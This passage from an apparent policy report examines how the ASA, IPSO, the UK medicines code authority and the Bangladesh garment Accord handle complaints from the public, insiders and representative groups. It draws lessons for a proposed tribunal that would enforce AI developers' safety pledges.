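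The ASA has shifted resources from complaints to proactive work. In 2012 it spent 67 per cent of its regulatory resources on complaints and 5 per cent on proactive work. By the end of 2025 complaints took 38 per cent and proactive work 45 per cent. Only 56 per cent of complainants were satisfied when the Council decided against investigating, below the ASA's target of 65 per cent, though people are unlikely to be satisfied when their complaints are rejected. Parker sees room to shift further, but says that complaints work remains vital and that the ASA must not cut it too far or too fast. That seems right, because members of the public can object to something that nobody at the ASA had thought of, whereas the models search for problems that somebody has already specified.

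### What neither route can see

Public complaints and automated monitoring both start from material visible outside the company. The person who complained about SoulTalk had seen its advertisement, and the monitoring software can scan only what it can collect.

The investigation can go further than that because the advertiser has to support its claim, as at NAD. The advertising code requires it to hold documentary evidence for anything that can be objectively proved. For example, the consumer group Which? challenged easyJet's statement that a large cabin bag cost "from £5.99". The airline insisted that the price was correct and available on various routes, but could not give exact figures. The ASA upheld the complaint, according to Gordons' *ASA ruling against airline* (2026).

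A case about Qatar Airways comes closer to a safety pledge, because it concerned something the company said it would do. The ASA's *Qatar Airways Group QCSC* records that the monitoring system flagged LinkedIn advertisements inviting corporate customers to "bulk offset the carbon emissions for your past and future flights". The airline showed that it had an offsetting programme but, as Mason (2026) explains in *ASA monthly insights July 2026*, could not satisfy the ASA that the programme would fully offset the emissions of the particular flights customers had booked.

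A tribunal could test some safety pledges in the same way. If a developer advertised that it had tested a model for every danger listed in its safety framework, the tribunal could ask for the results. Monitoring would also work well for promises to publish. There are so few leading AI developers that one employee with a list of deadlines could track their system cards, and software could list any promised tests missing from them. The public could help check safeguards, since a user may notice that a chatbot readily does something its developer promised to prevent.

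But the ASA had some reason to look closely at the Qatar Airways claim. It was already running a project on carbon offsetting in air travel, and the airline had promised a great deal. If Tarn broke its promise on computing power, its website and product would look the same, so a tribunal would have no such hint. A secret decision to skip an internal safety review would be just as hard to detect from outside.

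A tribunal could instead require every developer to prove once a year that it had kept its internal promises, even if nothing looked suspicious. The ASA's rule that companies must hold evidence for their claims would be a good basis for this. However, the process would be much more like an audit than like scanning advertisements. Unless the tribunal could inspect Tarn's systems, the company would still choose which records to send.

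## People affected and groups that speak for them: the UK press regulator IPSO

The ASA hears almost anyone's complaint about any advertisement. The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which regulates most British newspapers and magazines, also lets anyone complain about a significant inaccuracy, but it normally accepts complaints about privacy, harassment or discrimination only from the person affected or a group representing those affected.

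IPSO replaced the Press Complaints Commission as press regulator in September 2014, after the Leveson Inquiry into press conduct. Publishers join by choice, sign a contract with IPSO and pay for its work. The Guardian, The Independent and the Financial Times are not members, according to IPSO's *Complaints FAQs*. Complaining is free. IPSO judges complaints against the 16 clauses of the Editors' Code of Practice.

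### Who has standing

IPSO's rule, which Johnson quotes in *Understanding third-party complaints*, covers three kinds of complainant:

- a person whom the alleged breach has "personally and directly affected"
- a representative group affected by the alleged breach, if the breach is significant and there is substantial public interest in IPSO considering the complaint
- a third party who wants to correct a significant inaccuracy

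IPSO "may, but is not obliged to" consider these complaints, so meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee a decision. It must also take into account the position of whoever is most closely involved.

Third parties can complain to IPSO about accuracy because many inaccuracies have no particular victim. If a newspaper misreports a statistic, it misleads all its readers a little, and any of them can point to the right figure. Johnson, a standards officer at IPSO, lists third-party complaints the regulator has investigated about climate change, benefit payments and whether jackals are coming to the UK.

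When the alleged inaccuracy is about a person, IPSO asks whether it could establish the facts without that person, and whether it would be right to publish findings about them without their knowledge or consent. A complaint can fail on these grounds however many people make it. In 2022 the Mail on Sunday reported that Conservatives were accusing Angela Rayner, then Labour's deputy leader, of a "Basic Instinct ploy" to distract Boris Johnson in Parliament. Press Gazette reported that IPSO rejected all 6,000 complaints because none came from Rayner or her representatives. IPSO explained in *Mail on Sunday article headlined "Stone the crows!"* that the complaints would have required findings about things Rayner had supposedly said and done, which it could not make without her.

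### Why strangers cannot complain about privacy or harassment

Moseley, in *Explaining third party complaints*, gives IPSO's reasons for the stricter rule on the other clauses. He is a complaints officer there.

The first is consent, because a stranger doesn't know how the subject of a story feels about the coverage or whether they want to complain. IPSO also publishes its Complaints Committee's decisions, so an unwanted case could bring private details back into public view.

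Complaints from strangers also raise a problem of evidence. In an investigation, the newspaper explains what it did and the complainant responds. If a reporter says that a widow invited him in, neither IPSO nor a complainant who is a stranger to her can contradict him.

The last reason is that newspapers often settle complaints with a correction or a private apology, and only the person affected can say whether that is enough.

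People who don't feel able to complain themselves can authorise a relative, friend or solicitor to complain for them. IPSO won't act without that permission, however many other people object. In 2024 more than 1,000 people complained about a Sun article headlined "Family's tributes to sword lad, 14". IPSO investigated none of the complaints because nobody had complained on the family's behalf or with their permission, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. That seems right for a grieving family, who may well want to avoid a public argument about the article. But it also means a newspaper can escape a ruling because its victim is too distressed, or too frightened of more coverage, to complain.

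### The Duchess of Sussex and The Sun

Representative groups partly solve this problem. In 2015, IPSO ruled for the first time on a complaint from such a group, Trans Media Watch. It found that a Sun column by Rod Liddle had discriminated against Emily Brothers, a parliamentary candidate. IPSO (2015) noted that the group had acted with Brothers's consent.

In December 2022 The Sun published a column in which Jeremy Clarkson wrote that he hated the Duchess of Sussex and dreamed of crowds humiliating her in public. More than 25,100 people complained, a record for IPSO, but the Duchess was not one of them.

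IPSO took forward only two complaints, from the Fawcett Society, which campaigns for gender equality, and the WILDE Foundation, which supports women and girls who have suffered abuse. IPSO's *Complaints investigated over Jeremy Clarkson’s article on the Duchess of Sussex* (2023) records that both groups said the alleged breaches had affected them. IPSO accepted that they represented women, that the potential breach was significant and that the public interest justified considering the complaints. The Irish Times' *UK press watchdog upholds complaint that Clarkson column was sexist* (2023) reports that IPSO gave the Duchess a chance to comment, and she indicated that she did not oppose the groups' complaint.

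IPSO's usual reasons for refusing third-party complaints were weak in this case. Brothers had apparently asked for a complaint to be made. The Duchess had not, but she had no objection. The evidence was the column itself, so IPSO could judge it without her testimony, whereas in the Rayner case it would have needed to find out what had happened between politicians. A published ruling would also be of some use to the women the groups spoke for, whatever the Duchess thought of it.

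The Sun had already removed the column and apologised. Press Gazette reported that the newspaper accepted it should not have published the piece, but argued that the complaints concerned "taste and judgment", which IPSO does not regulate.

In June 2023 the Complaints Committee upheld one part of the complaint, finding that the column contained a pejorative and prejudicial reference to the Duchess's sex. The committee based this on several passages read together, though no single one was necessarily a breach. Clarkson had attributed her influence over her husband to "vivid bedroom promises", compared his own hatred of her only with his hatred of two other women, and ended with the fantasy of her humiliation. The committee rejected the complaints about race and accuracy, and held that one article was not enough to be harassment. The Sun had to publish IPSO's summary of the findings on the page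 where the column usually appeared, and to flag it on the front page.

IPSO's decision to hear the groups was nearly as controversial as its ruling. Spiked's *The Jeremy Clarkson ruling is an outrageous attack on press freedom* (2023) argued that a few feminists could not represent all British women, and that any small activist group could now claim to speak for part of society and demand action against a newspaper. Fraser Nelson, then editor of The Spectator, also objected to activists complaining on someone else's behalf.

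Spiked has a point about representation, since nobody elected the Fawcett Society to speak for women. But a group cannot get a hearing just by calling itself representative. IPSO asks whom it represents and how, why the breach is significant and how a case would serve the public interest, and the committee can still refuse the complaint. IPSO also rarely finds a breach of the discrimination clause it was applying here. Press Gazette found only two earlier ones on IPSO's website.

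The case is useful to other tribunals because the test for standing differed from the test for a breach. The groups could complain because the column affected women generally, but they won on what it said about one woman, since the discrimination clause covers comments about individuals.

### How many complaints IPSO upholds

Most complaints get nowhere near a ruling. The Press Recognition Panel reviewed IPSO's record in May 2026, using IPSO's published figures:

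| Year | Complaints rejected or assessed | Investigated | Upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7,876 | 364 | 52 |
| 2024 | 6,524 | 307 | 43 |
| 2025 | 6,284 | 364 | 53 |

(The investigated figure for 2025 leaves out 191 complaints that IPSO recorded as "not lead", a category missing from earlier years' figures.)

IPSO upheld fewer than 1 per cent of complaints each year. The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO’s complaints process* concludes that IPSO gives the public no effective protection. It also criticises a recent rule change that lets IPSO reject more complaints without writing to explain why.

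The Panel is not a neutral observer, because a Royal Charter established it in 2014 to oversee a rival system. Under that system, press regulators can apply for formal recognition that they meet certain standards. The Panel has recognised a smaller regulator called Impress. IPSO has said it will not apply, according to WordDisk's *Independent Press Standards Organisation*. The Panel's review encourages publishers to join a recognised regulator or to reform existing bodies so that they qualify.

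IPSO's main defence is that 68 per cent of its investigations had a favourable outcome for the complainant, according to its 2025 annual report. The Panel replied that upheld complaints and settlements together made up less than 4 per cent of all complaints recorded that year. Both figures can be correct, because IPSO counts only the complaints it investigated. A low rate among all complaints does not in itself discredit IPSO, because many people complain about things that the Code allows. But IPSO's figure leaves out anyone it was wrong to turn away.

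Settlements also matter more than either percentage shows. Of the 307 complaints IPSO investigated in 2024, 166 ended with an agreed or satisfactory remedy and only 43 with a finding against the publisher. A quick correction may satisfy the complainant, but nobody else learns whether the newspaper broke the Code.

IPSO also cites a 2023 outside review by Sir Bill Jeffrey, which found it "well-led and managed". Lord Faulks, then IPSO's chair, welcomed Parliament's repeal of a law that might have made publishers outside a recognised regulator pay the legal costs of people who sued them. The law had never been brought into force. Faulks said publishers could no longer be forced into "state-backed regulation". IPSO does not appear to have published a point-by-point reply to the Panel's 2026 review.

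IPSO's statistics don't show how many complaints fail because of the rule on standing. Its breakdown for 2024 has lines for late complaints and for publications it doesn't regulate, but none for complainants who were not affected. The same report counts 1,113 complaints against The Sun as rejected, and most of the roughly one thousand about the "sword lad" article must be among them. A note to the table describes rejected complaints as raising no possible breach of the Code, although IPSO had turned these away because it lacked the family's permission. If a tribunal for AI safety pledges recorded refusals this way, companies could appear to be keeping their pledges when complaints against them had been refused under a restrictive rule on standing.

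### Mass complaints through Newscord

In May 2026 IPSO received more complaints in under two weeks than in any full year of the previous three. The complaints were about newspaper coverage of Misan Harriman, a filmmaker who chairs the Southbank Centre, a London arts venue. After a man attacked two Jewish men with a knife in Golders Green, Harriman alleged that the media had ignored the attacker's attempt to kill a Muslim man the same day. The Telegraph reported that he had shared a "conspiracy", and several papers followed with critical articles.

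Newscord, an online platform that campaigns against media bias, offered its users a tool that wrote detailed complaints for them at the click of a button. Ponsford (2026), in *IPSO notifies Information Commissioner over ‘AI-generated’ Misan Harriman complaints*, gives IPSO's count by publication:

| Publication | Complaints |
|---|---|
| Telegraph.co.uk | 8,237 |
| Express.co.uk | 8,091 |
| Daily Mail | 7,580 |
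| The Times | 903 |

These were accuracy complaints, which anyone may make. But IPSO found that the same person often seemed to have sent several differently worded complaints about the same coverage. It suspected that AI had written many of them, and was unsure whether the people named had seen them. Some told IPSO they had not understood that Newscord would share their data with the regulator, and had not consented to this.

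IPSO wrote to everyone who had complained through the platform, explaining how it would use their data. It also told the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, what had happened and asked for guidance on complaints whose supposed authors might not know what the complaints said.

Meanwhile Harriman had complained himself, alleging inaccuracy, harassment and discrimination by the four newspapers, according to Novara Media's *Four Newspapers May Have Breached Regulator’s Code Over Media Hit Job*. IPSO took his complaints forward in the normal way, and the papers had 28 days to try to settle with him. Newscord's founder, Nima Akram, credited the "massive volume of complaints" for this in an interview for The New Arab's *UK press regulator to investigate 'smear campaign' against pro-Palestine advocate Misan Harriman*. That is doubtful, because Harriman was directly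 affected and his complaints met IPSO's rule without help from Newscord's users.

Any tribunal that accepts complaints from the public now has to expect large numbers of them to be generated by software. The ASA tries not to give undue weight to template emails, but a template is hard to recognise when software rewords every letter. IPSO could at least give priority to Harriman, the one complainant who was plainly affected. A safety tribunal might receive 25,000 generated complaints about a broken pledge, with none from anyone plainly affected. It would do better to treat them as a single case and look for the complaint with the best evidence, since the number of complaints proves very little.

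### Powers that IPSO has never used

IPSO can act without a complaint. In exceptional circumstances, its Board can start an own-initiative case by asking the Complaints Committee to investigate a possible breach of the Code. IPSO can also open a standards investigation into serious and systematic breaches, and it can impose fines. According to the Press Recognition Panel, it had not opened a standards investigation or imposed a fine by May 2026.

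IPSO's *Board Minutes* (2025) show that in September 2025 the Board confirmed nine panellists in case a standards investigation was needed.

Wragg, a professor of media law writing for the campaign group Hacked Off, argues in *Professor Arday, IPSO, and the press* that IPSO is afraid to use its powers because membership is voluntary and angry publishers would leave. Wragg points out that the publisher Northern & Shell left the Press Complaints Commission. The explanation is plausible but hard to prove. IPSO's members agreed in 2024 to fund it for five more years, which should make a sudden exit less of a threat. But an AI safety tribunal might have only a handful of members, and losing one would hurt it much more.

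IPSO came under pressure in August 2026 over newspaper coverage of Jason Arday, a former Cambridge professor. He died after weeks of reports on allegations that he had plagiarised his PhD thesis and embellished some of his achievements. The university that awarded the PhD said it had looked into the allegations and concluded that he had not plagiarised. More than 50 MPs and peers asked IPSO to investigate whether the coverage had been proportionate (Barber, 2026, *More than 50 MPs and peers call for press regulator to investigate*). The media had published 249 articles about him in 22 days, 188 of them after he resigned.

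A complaint about one article is a poor way to raise that question. In the Duchess's case, the harassment claim failed because it rested on a single article. The concern about Arday was the quantity of coverage across many titles, and each title could defend its own share. Newscord again offered one-click complaints, but framed them as accuracy complaints. IPSO could examine a wider pattern through a standards investigation, but not The Guardian's coverage, because the paper is not a member. The Guardian has defended its reporting as careful and responsible, according to *Guardian condemns 'racialised' abuse of its journalists in Jason Arday death aftermath* (Tobitt, 2026). IPSO does not appear to have announced an investigation by early December.

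### The whistleblowing service

IPSO also runs a whistleblowing service for journalists who come under pressure to break the Editors' Code. IPSO (2025) advertised it in social media posts, alongside a separate service that gives journalists confidential advice on how to follow the Code.

No ruling or investigation is publicly known to have started with a call to the whistleblowing service. IPSO's 2024 figures include privacy notices and proactive approaches to people who might need help, but not whistleblowers. Some calls may have led to a private conversation with an editor, which would leave no public record.

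The standing rule makes it hard for a journalist to complain about an editor's instructions. Suppose an editor tells a reporter to keep telephoning a bereaved family. The reporter isn't the person harassed, so she cannot bring the complaint herself, and the family may not know that the editor gave the order. IPSO could use what she knows in an own-initiative case or a standards investigation, but it reserves own-initiative cases for exceptional circumstances and has never carried out a standards investigation.

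### When a breach harms nobody in particular

IPSO's affected-person rule would exclude most complaints about AI safety pledges. Suppose a developer skips a promised test, and this adds one in ten million to each of 70 million people's chance of being hurt. On average, seven more people would be hurt, but nobody could identify them at the time of the complaint, so none of the 70 million could show that the breach had affected them personally and directly.

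A representative group would also have trouble bringing a complaint. The Fawcett Society could at least say that it spoke for women. A group that claimed to represent everyone at risk from an AI accident would be speaking for people who disagree about how much risk is acceptable, including many who like the product and want the next version soon. Trade unions have a clearer claim to represent workers because they have members and elected officers, but most groups that watch AI developers can't make a similar claim.

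That leaves the rule on accuracy, which might help with some pledges. If Tarn, the invented developer, falsely said it had kept its promise on computing power, anyone could complain about that statement. But Tarn could avoid such complaints by never mentioning the subject again after making the promise. A safety tribunal would therefore have to let third parties complain about broken promises as well as false statements.

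IPSO's own reasons are a weak argument against that. A complaint about Tarn's computing power would not intrude on anyone's grief, and there is no victim who would need to consent or who could settle the matter by accepting a private apology. Only the problem of evidence remains, because a stranger could not contradict Tarn's account of its computers, just as a stranger could not contradict a reporter's account of a conversation with a widow.

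Some safety pledges, however, protect identifiable people. If a chatbot encouraged a teenager to harm himself despite its developer's promised safeguards, his parents might not want a campaign group to put his conversations before a tribunal. IPSO's rule that the family must agree would be worth keeping in such cases.

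## Insiders, anonymous complainants and self-reports: the UK medicines code

The tribunal that enforces the British drug industry's code has done more with insiders' complaints than IPSO has. From 2023 to 2025 it took forward 31 complaints from people who said they worked, or had worked, for the company they complained about. But 23 of these came in 2023 and only two in 2025, and the published figures don't fully explain the fall.

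The tribunal is the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA). The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), the companies' trade association, set it up in 1993 to run the code independently of the association. The code covers how companies promote prescription medicines, what they pay doctors and what they tell patients. ABPI members have to follow it, and more than sixty other companies have agreed to. According to the ABPI (2024), these companies together include virtually every pharmaceutical company operating in the UK.

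### Who may complain, and what the company learns

The rules have no test of standing. The PMCPA must assign someone to a case whenever it "receives information from which it appears" that a company may have broken the code, whoever sent the information. Individuals pay nothing to complain and may do so anonymously, though the PMCPA warns that it may give anonymous evidence less weight.

The PMCPA does not tell the company who complained. If the company cannot respond without a fact that might identify the complainant, the PMCPA asks the complainant's permission to share it, and may close the case if the complainant refuses. It also asks individual complainants whether they have an interest in the matter, such as being a current or former employee, and passes the answer to the company.

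The engineer at Tarn, the invented AI developer, could therefore keep her name secret, but Tarn would learn that the complainant was an employee, which might be enough to identify her in so small a team. She would be safer as a non-contactable complainant, though she would lose most of her rights in the case.

The PMCPA encourages insiders to try the company's own whistleblowing procedure first, but does not require it. It may also delay a complaint if an employment tribunal is considering essentially the same facts, which could easily happen if an insider lost her job after raising a concern.

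### The two screening steps

A senior member of staff, the case preparation manager, screens each complaint twice. The manager first decides, from the complaint alone, whether it shows that a company "may have contravened the Code". If it does, the company has 15 working days to respond. The manager then decides whether there is a prima facie case, which the PMCPA's *Constitution and Procedure* (2025) describes as enough evidence to justify a closer look by the Code of Practice Panel. The Panel has at least two members, who may not include the manager who prepared the case.

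Under the UK medicines code, the complainant has to prove the complaint on the balance of probabilities, whereas at NAD and the ASA the advertiser has to support its own claims. The PMCPA's draft *Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority Constitution and Procedure* (2023) describes the Authority as "not an investigatory body as such" and the process as essentially adversarial. The manager can ask the company for documents and invite evidence from third parties, but most of the evidence has to come from the two sides.

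Complainants can challenge a refusal at either screening step. At the first, they can usually ask for an independent referee, and at the second, they can insist that the Panel decide the case anyway. A non-contactable complainant can do neither, because the PMCPA has no way to tell her that it has refused her complaint.

She cannot appeal against a ruling either. Companies appealed in 13 of the cases that began in 2024 and won at least partly in seven. Complainants appealed in only one.

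Being unreachable does have an advantage, because the company cannot offer the complainant money to withdraw. According to the PMCPA's training slides, *Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority Constitution and Procedure*, a complainant may currently withdraw without the company's consent until the company has responded. After that, the company apparently still has to agree. This would not prevent a settlement, since a company that had paid for a withdrawal would consent to it.

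### Rivals, self-reports and cases in the chief executive's name

Rival companies face stricter conditions than individuals. The complaining company's managing director or equivalent must authorise the complaint, which must name the clauses at issue. The company must also have offered to discuss the dispute at a senior level first.

A company that complains pays an administrative charge for each matter on which the Panel finds no breach. If the Panel finds a breach, the other company pays instead. NAD, by contrast, asks the complainant for its fee in advance. In 2025 the UK charge was £5,000 per matter for ABPI members and £6,000 for others, and it rose to £13,000 or £14,000 after an unsuccessful appeal.

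The PMCPA encourages self-reports, which it calls voluntary admissions, and its chief executive treats each one as a complaint. A company that reports itself still pays if the Panel finds a breach. It pays half as much if the case qualifies for a shorter procedure, introduced in October 2024 for fairly simple breaches that the company accepts. But the discount also applies when somebody else complains, so it gives companies little reason to report themselves first.

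The chief executive can also take up cases after press criticism, after the PMCPA's own checks on advertising, or when a company seems to have broken an earlier undertaking. In a press case, the PMCPA treats the journalist as the complainant and asks whether they want to take part. A similar route could be useful for AI safety pledges, because an insider could talk to a reporter and the tribunal could then open a case from the article without the insider filing anything. However, the PMCPA took forward only one case arising from media criticism in 2023 and none in the next two years.

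### Who gets through

The PMCPA's annual report for 2025 breaks down the cases it took forward by who brought them:

| Source | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health professionals, unverified | 62 | 81 | 46 |
| Health professionals, verified | 6 | 2 | 15 |
| Members of the public | 16 | 9 | 12 |
| Former employees or contractors | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Current employees or contractors | 10 | 3 | 1 |
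| Rival companies | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Self-reports | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Media criticism | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Other or not specified | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 130 | 119 | 100 |

These categories depend on how complainants describe themselves. The PMCPA counts health professionals as verified if it can confirm their profession, for instance from a National Health Service email address.

Many of the 262 complaints received in 2025 failed because they were about clinics, pharmacies or influencers, which the code does not cover.

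| Source, 2025 | Received | Taken forward | Stopped | Not about a drug company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival companies | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Health professionals, verified | 20 | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Health professionals, unverified | 78 | 46 | 28 | 4 |
| Members of the public | 54 | 12 | 28 | 14 |
| Current and former staff or contractors | 14 | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| Other or not specified | 82 | 12 | 21 | 49 |

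Rivals' complaints went forward far more often than insiders' complaints, but a managing director had already approved each one, knowing that the company would have to pay if it lost. Insiders did not do much worse than the public. Two of their 13 complaints went forward, compared with about four at the public's rate, which was 30 per cent after leaving out complaints that were not about drug companies. With so few complaints, the difference could easily be chance.

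Sixty-five complaints in 2025 came from non-contactable complainants, and 19 of them went forward. The annual report gives enough figures to work out where the others failed:

| Stage reached, 2025 | Non-contactable | Contactable |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint was about a drug company | 58 | 134 |
| PMCPA sent it to the company | 26 | 93 |
| PMCPA took it forward | 19 | 81 |

Most of the gap arises at the first step, before the company responds. The PMCPA sent on 45 per cent of the non-contactable complaints and 69 per cent of the others. When a complaint has too little detail, the PMCPA gives the complainant a chance to add more, which it cannot do if they left no contact details. The non-contactable complaints may also have been weaker to begin with. The figures cannot separate these two explanations or show how many of the 14 insiders were non-contactable.

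The annual report does not break down rulings by type of complainant either. The Panel or the Appeal Board found at least one breach in 58 per cent of the cases from 2024, but the rate for insiders' cases may have been higher or lower.

### Why there are fewer cases from insiders

Weak evidence may explain part of the fall, but at least some of it must have happened before screening, because fewer people complained and said they were insiders. When the PMCPA stops a complaint about a drug company before asking for a response, it is most often because the complaint lacks evidence or falls outside the code. This may well account for the 11 insiders' complaints it stopped in 2025. But even if all 11 had gone forward, the total would have been 13, compared with 23 in 2023.

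The rules also changed in October 2024. The PMCPA can now stop a complaint that lacks the detail a company needs to respond, and the rules warn that refusing to share identifying facts may end the case. Both changes could affect a nervous employee more than a hospital doctor. But they came too late to explain most of the fall, because the number of insiders' cases had already dropped to six in 2024, and the old rules applied for the first nine months of that year. The PMCPA may have started screening more strictly before the new rules took effect, but the figures don't show whether it did.

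The way complaints are counted also changed. Before 2024, the annual figures left out nearly all the complaints that the PMCPA stopped at the first step. This shouldn't affect the number taken forward, but it means nobody can tell from the figures how many insiders complained in 2023, or what share of their complaints were taken forward.

Some insiders may have started calling themselves health professionals. Many people who work for drug companies are doctors or pharmacists, so they could do this truthfully, and they have a good reason to, since the PMCPA tells the company if a complainant is an employee. Between 2023 and 2024, cases from self-described insiders fell by 17 and cases from unverified health professionals rose by 19, as one would expect if people had switched labels. But in 2025 cases from unverified health professionals fell by 35, and cases from insiders did not recover.

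Insiders may also have had less to complain about, or more of them may have used their companies' internal procedures. And 2023 may have been an unusual year. A couple of persistent former employees could have noticeably changed that year's figure, because one person can produce several cases. In 2025, four complainants accounted for 29 of the complaints received, including eight cases from a single complaint about eight companies.

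A rival could also pose as an unverified health professional to avoid the charge and the talks with the other company. The figures contain no evidence of this, but a tribunal that lets complainants describe themselves cannot rule it out. A safety tribunal that wanted to know whether insiders were using it would do better to record separately, and in confidence, what it had verified about each complainant. It would not have to share this with the company.

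### The Astellas case

The PMCPA's best-known case shows what a complainant can achieve without giving a name or address. In January 2015, a health professional complained about Astellas, a Japanese drug company. The complainant was an outsider who had attended a meeting in Milan the year before.

In the PMCPA's *Case AUTH/2747/1/15 Anonymous health professional v Astellas Pharma Europe*, the complainant alleged that Astellas had used an advisory meeting to promote its drug enzalutamide for a use that European regulators had not yet approved. The company had brought more than 100 specialists to an airport hotel and paid most of them €1,000 each to advise it on prostate cancer. The Panel agreed that the meeting was not a genuine advisory one. The specialists had spent less than half the time giving advice and had not needed to prepare. The Panel found several breaches, including one of Clause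 2, which it reserves for conduct that discredits the industry.

The Panel could not decide whether Astellas had broken the rule against promoting an unapproved use, because the case preparation manager had mistakenly failed to cite the relevant clause when screening the case. A complainant who was in touch with the PMCPA might have noticed the omission.

The second complaint arrived in July 2015 from someone who appeared to be an Astellas employee and also left no contact details. Astellas had told the PMCPA that it chose the specialists for their clinical expertise and experience of treating the disease. The new complainant said Astellas knew this was false and enclosed a briefing that the company had sent to its national offices. In it, Astellas asked for doctors with "the potential to be local product champions" who were also "data naïve", meaning they had not been to an earlier Astellas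 advisory meeting.

Astellas had recently trained its staff on the lessons of the first case, which is probably how the complainant learned what the company had told the PMCPA. The PMCPA's *Case AUTH/2780/7/15 Anonymous, non-contactable employee v Astellas* notes that other employees had raised concerns internally in November 2013, and that the company received an anonymous internal complaint in January 2014, a month before the meeting. Astellas said it had dealt with these concerns by revising the criteria for choosing the doctors, but the Panel found no new criteria in the emails that supposedly announced the revision.

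The Panel ruled that Astellas had misled it. The company then found an email in which a senior employee told the team to take an unacceptable objective off the agenda to help get the meeting approved. The email made clear that it was still a key objective. Astellas blamed this one person and denied any deliberate attempt to mislead. The Appeal Board publicly reprimanded the company's European and UK arms and ordered an audit of both.

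The PMCPA carried out the audits in December 2015 and reported an institutional failure at Astellas Europe to follow the rules. Some employees lied to the auditors as well, so the audits did not establish the whole truth. The auditors also interviewed the group's global chief executive, and the Appeal Board thought this interview had been pivotal. After the audits, the Japanese parent company commissioned outside lawyers to investigate. They found that everybody involved in drafting the response to the first complaint had known about the original criteria. The Appeal Board called the affair "deception on a grand scale" and one of the worst cases it had ever considered.

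The ABPI suspended Astellas UK from membership for 12 months from 24 June 2016. Astellas Europe had carried out the deception, but it was not an ABPI member, so the association could suspend only its UK affiliate. In June 2017 the ABPI considered expelling Astellas UK but instead extended the suspension to two years, the longest its rules allowed. By April 2018 the PMCPA had audited each company five times.

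Three further cases began with self-reports that Astellas made between October 2016 and February 2017, according to the PMCPA's *Astellas UK’s suspension from membership of the ABPI extended* (2017). At least some of these were more worrying than the Milan meeting. The PMCPA's *Public reprimands and extension of Astellas’ suspension* describes a total failure over many years to control prescribing information (the facts doctors need to use a medicine safely). No outsider's complaint had exposed this. But Astellas was already suspended and under repeated audit when it reported itself, so the case is poor evidence that companies will do so without such pressure. The ABPI's board noted the self-reports when it decided against expulsion.

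The employee's complaint succeeded partly because it came with a document that contradicted a specific statement. The PMCPA didn't need to ask the complainant anything, since it could ask Astellas to explain the briefing. The engineer at Tarn had no such document, so her complaint might well have failed at the first step. If she had attached one page from the scheduling system, Tarn would at least have had to respond.

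The complaint also depended on the company's earlier answer. If a tribunal publishes a company's defence, employees who know the facts can see whether it is false. The PMCPA's published reports include the company's response in some detail. A safety tribunal could do the same, with trade secrets removed, and would gain a second chance to catch a false answer.

The anonymous complaints could not reveal who had lied. It took audits to do that, and the Appeal Board can order an audit only after a breach ruling or a report from the Panel about a company's conduct. The PMCPA therefore has strong powers to find out why a company broke the code, but much weaker powers to find out whether it did. Schemes that routinely inspect sites don't have to wait for a ruling. In Tarn's case, the whole dispute would be about whether the company had kept its promise, so an audit would be most useful at the start.

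### The time limit and the 2026 consultation

The PMCPA began piloting a time limit on complaints on 1 June 2025. It normally does not take forward complaints about activities that happened, or materials last used, more than two years earlier. The limit for social media is six months. PMCPA (2025) allows exceptions, for example where patient safety or the public interest is at stake, and complainants can appeal to an independent referee.

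The PMCPA stopped three complaints under the pilot time limit in 2025, too few to explain the small number of insiders' cases that year. The limit might also have deterred some people from complaining, which the PMCPA concedes it cannot measure. Such a limit affects insiders more than most complainants, because some will not speak until they have left the company and found another job. Both Astellas complaints would have been within the limit.

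From August to 21 September 2026, the PMCPA consulted on 21 proposed changes to its procedures. None would change who may complain or stop people from complaining anonymously. The changes still need approval from the Appeal Board, the ABPI's board and a general meeting of the ABPI's members. The PMCPA hopes to bring in the new rules in early 2027 (PMCPA, 2026).

Several of the proposals would affect complainants all the same:

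- The time limit would become a permanent rule, with the six-month version applying only to employees' personal social media accounts.
- The PMCPA could delay a complaint while another UK regulator looked into essentially the same facts.
- If the case preparation manager removed a clause from a complaint, the complainant could appeal only to the PMCPA's chief executive. At present, a complainant in a full case can insist on keeping the clause.
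- The PMCPA could check a wider range of companies' materials and activities without waiting for a complaint. It says that it wants to become more proactive.
- A company that left the scheme would remain liable for complaints received before it gave notice.

The last proposal would also help a tribunal for AI developers, because a company could not escape a case by resigning. The PMCPA has sometimes been unable to recover its costs when a company resigned during a case.

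To handle complaints about employees' social media posts more quickly, the PMCPA also considered closing a complaint if the company had the post removed within 48 hours. It decided not to pursue this for now, partly because the public would see no action and the threat of a published case would be weaker. By the same reasoning, a safety tribunal should still record a breach if a developer publishes a missing system card two days after a complaint.

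## Workers and unions as complainants: the garment factory safety Accord

The UK medicines tribunal normally sends in auditors only late in a case. Inspectors visit Bangladesh's garment factories every few months even if nobody has complained, and an investigator can visit unannounced after a worker complains.

In April 2013, Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Within weeks, clothing brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. By September 2026, 300 brands had signed its successor, the International Accord, according to the International Accord's *Status of Safety Remediation in Bangladesh*.

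The Accord is voluntary in the same sense as the other four schemes, since no brand had to join, but its promises are legally binding. The brands' contract is with unions, which represent the workers the promises protect, whereas IPSO's members sign a contract with IPSO itself. Unions also share control of the Accord. The International Accord's *Governance* page describes a steering committee with equal representation for brands and unions and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency.

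The brands promise in the contract to make their suppliers repair dangerous buildings and to stop buying from those that refuse. The factory owners are not parties to the contract. Since June 2020 a local body, the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council (RSC), has inspected factories and handled complaints in Bangladesh. A similar programme, the Pakistan Accord, began in January 2023.

### From the hotline to a binding decision

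Workers at the covered factories may complain, as may any person or organisation they choose to represent them. A rival factory or campaign group has no such right of its own, but the procedure RSC (2024) adopted lets its staff take up problems they learn of from the press or other sources.

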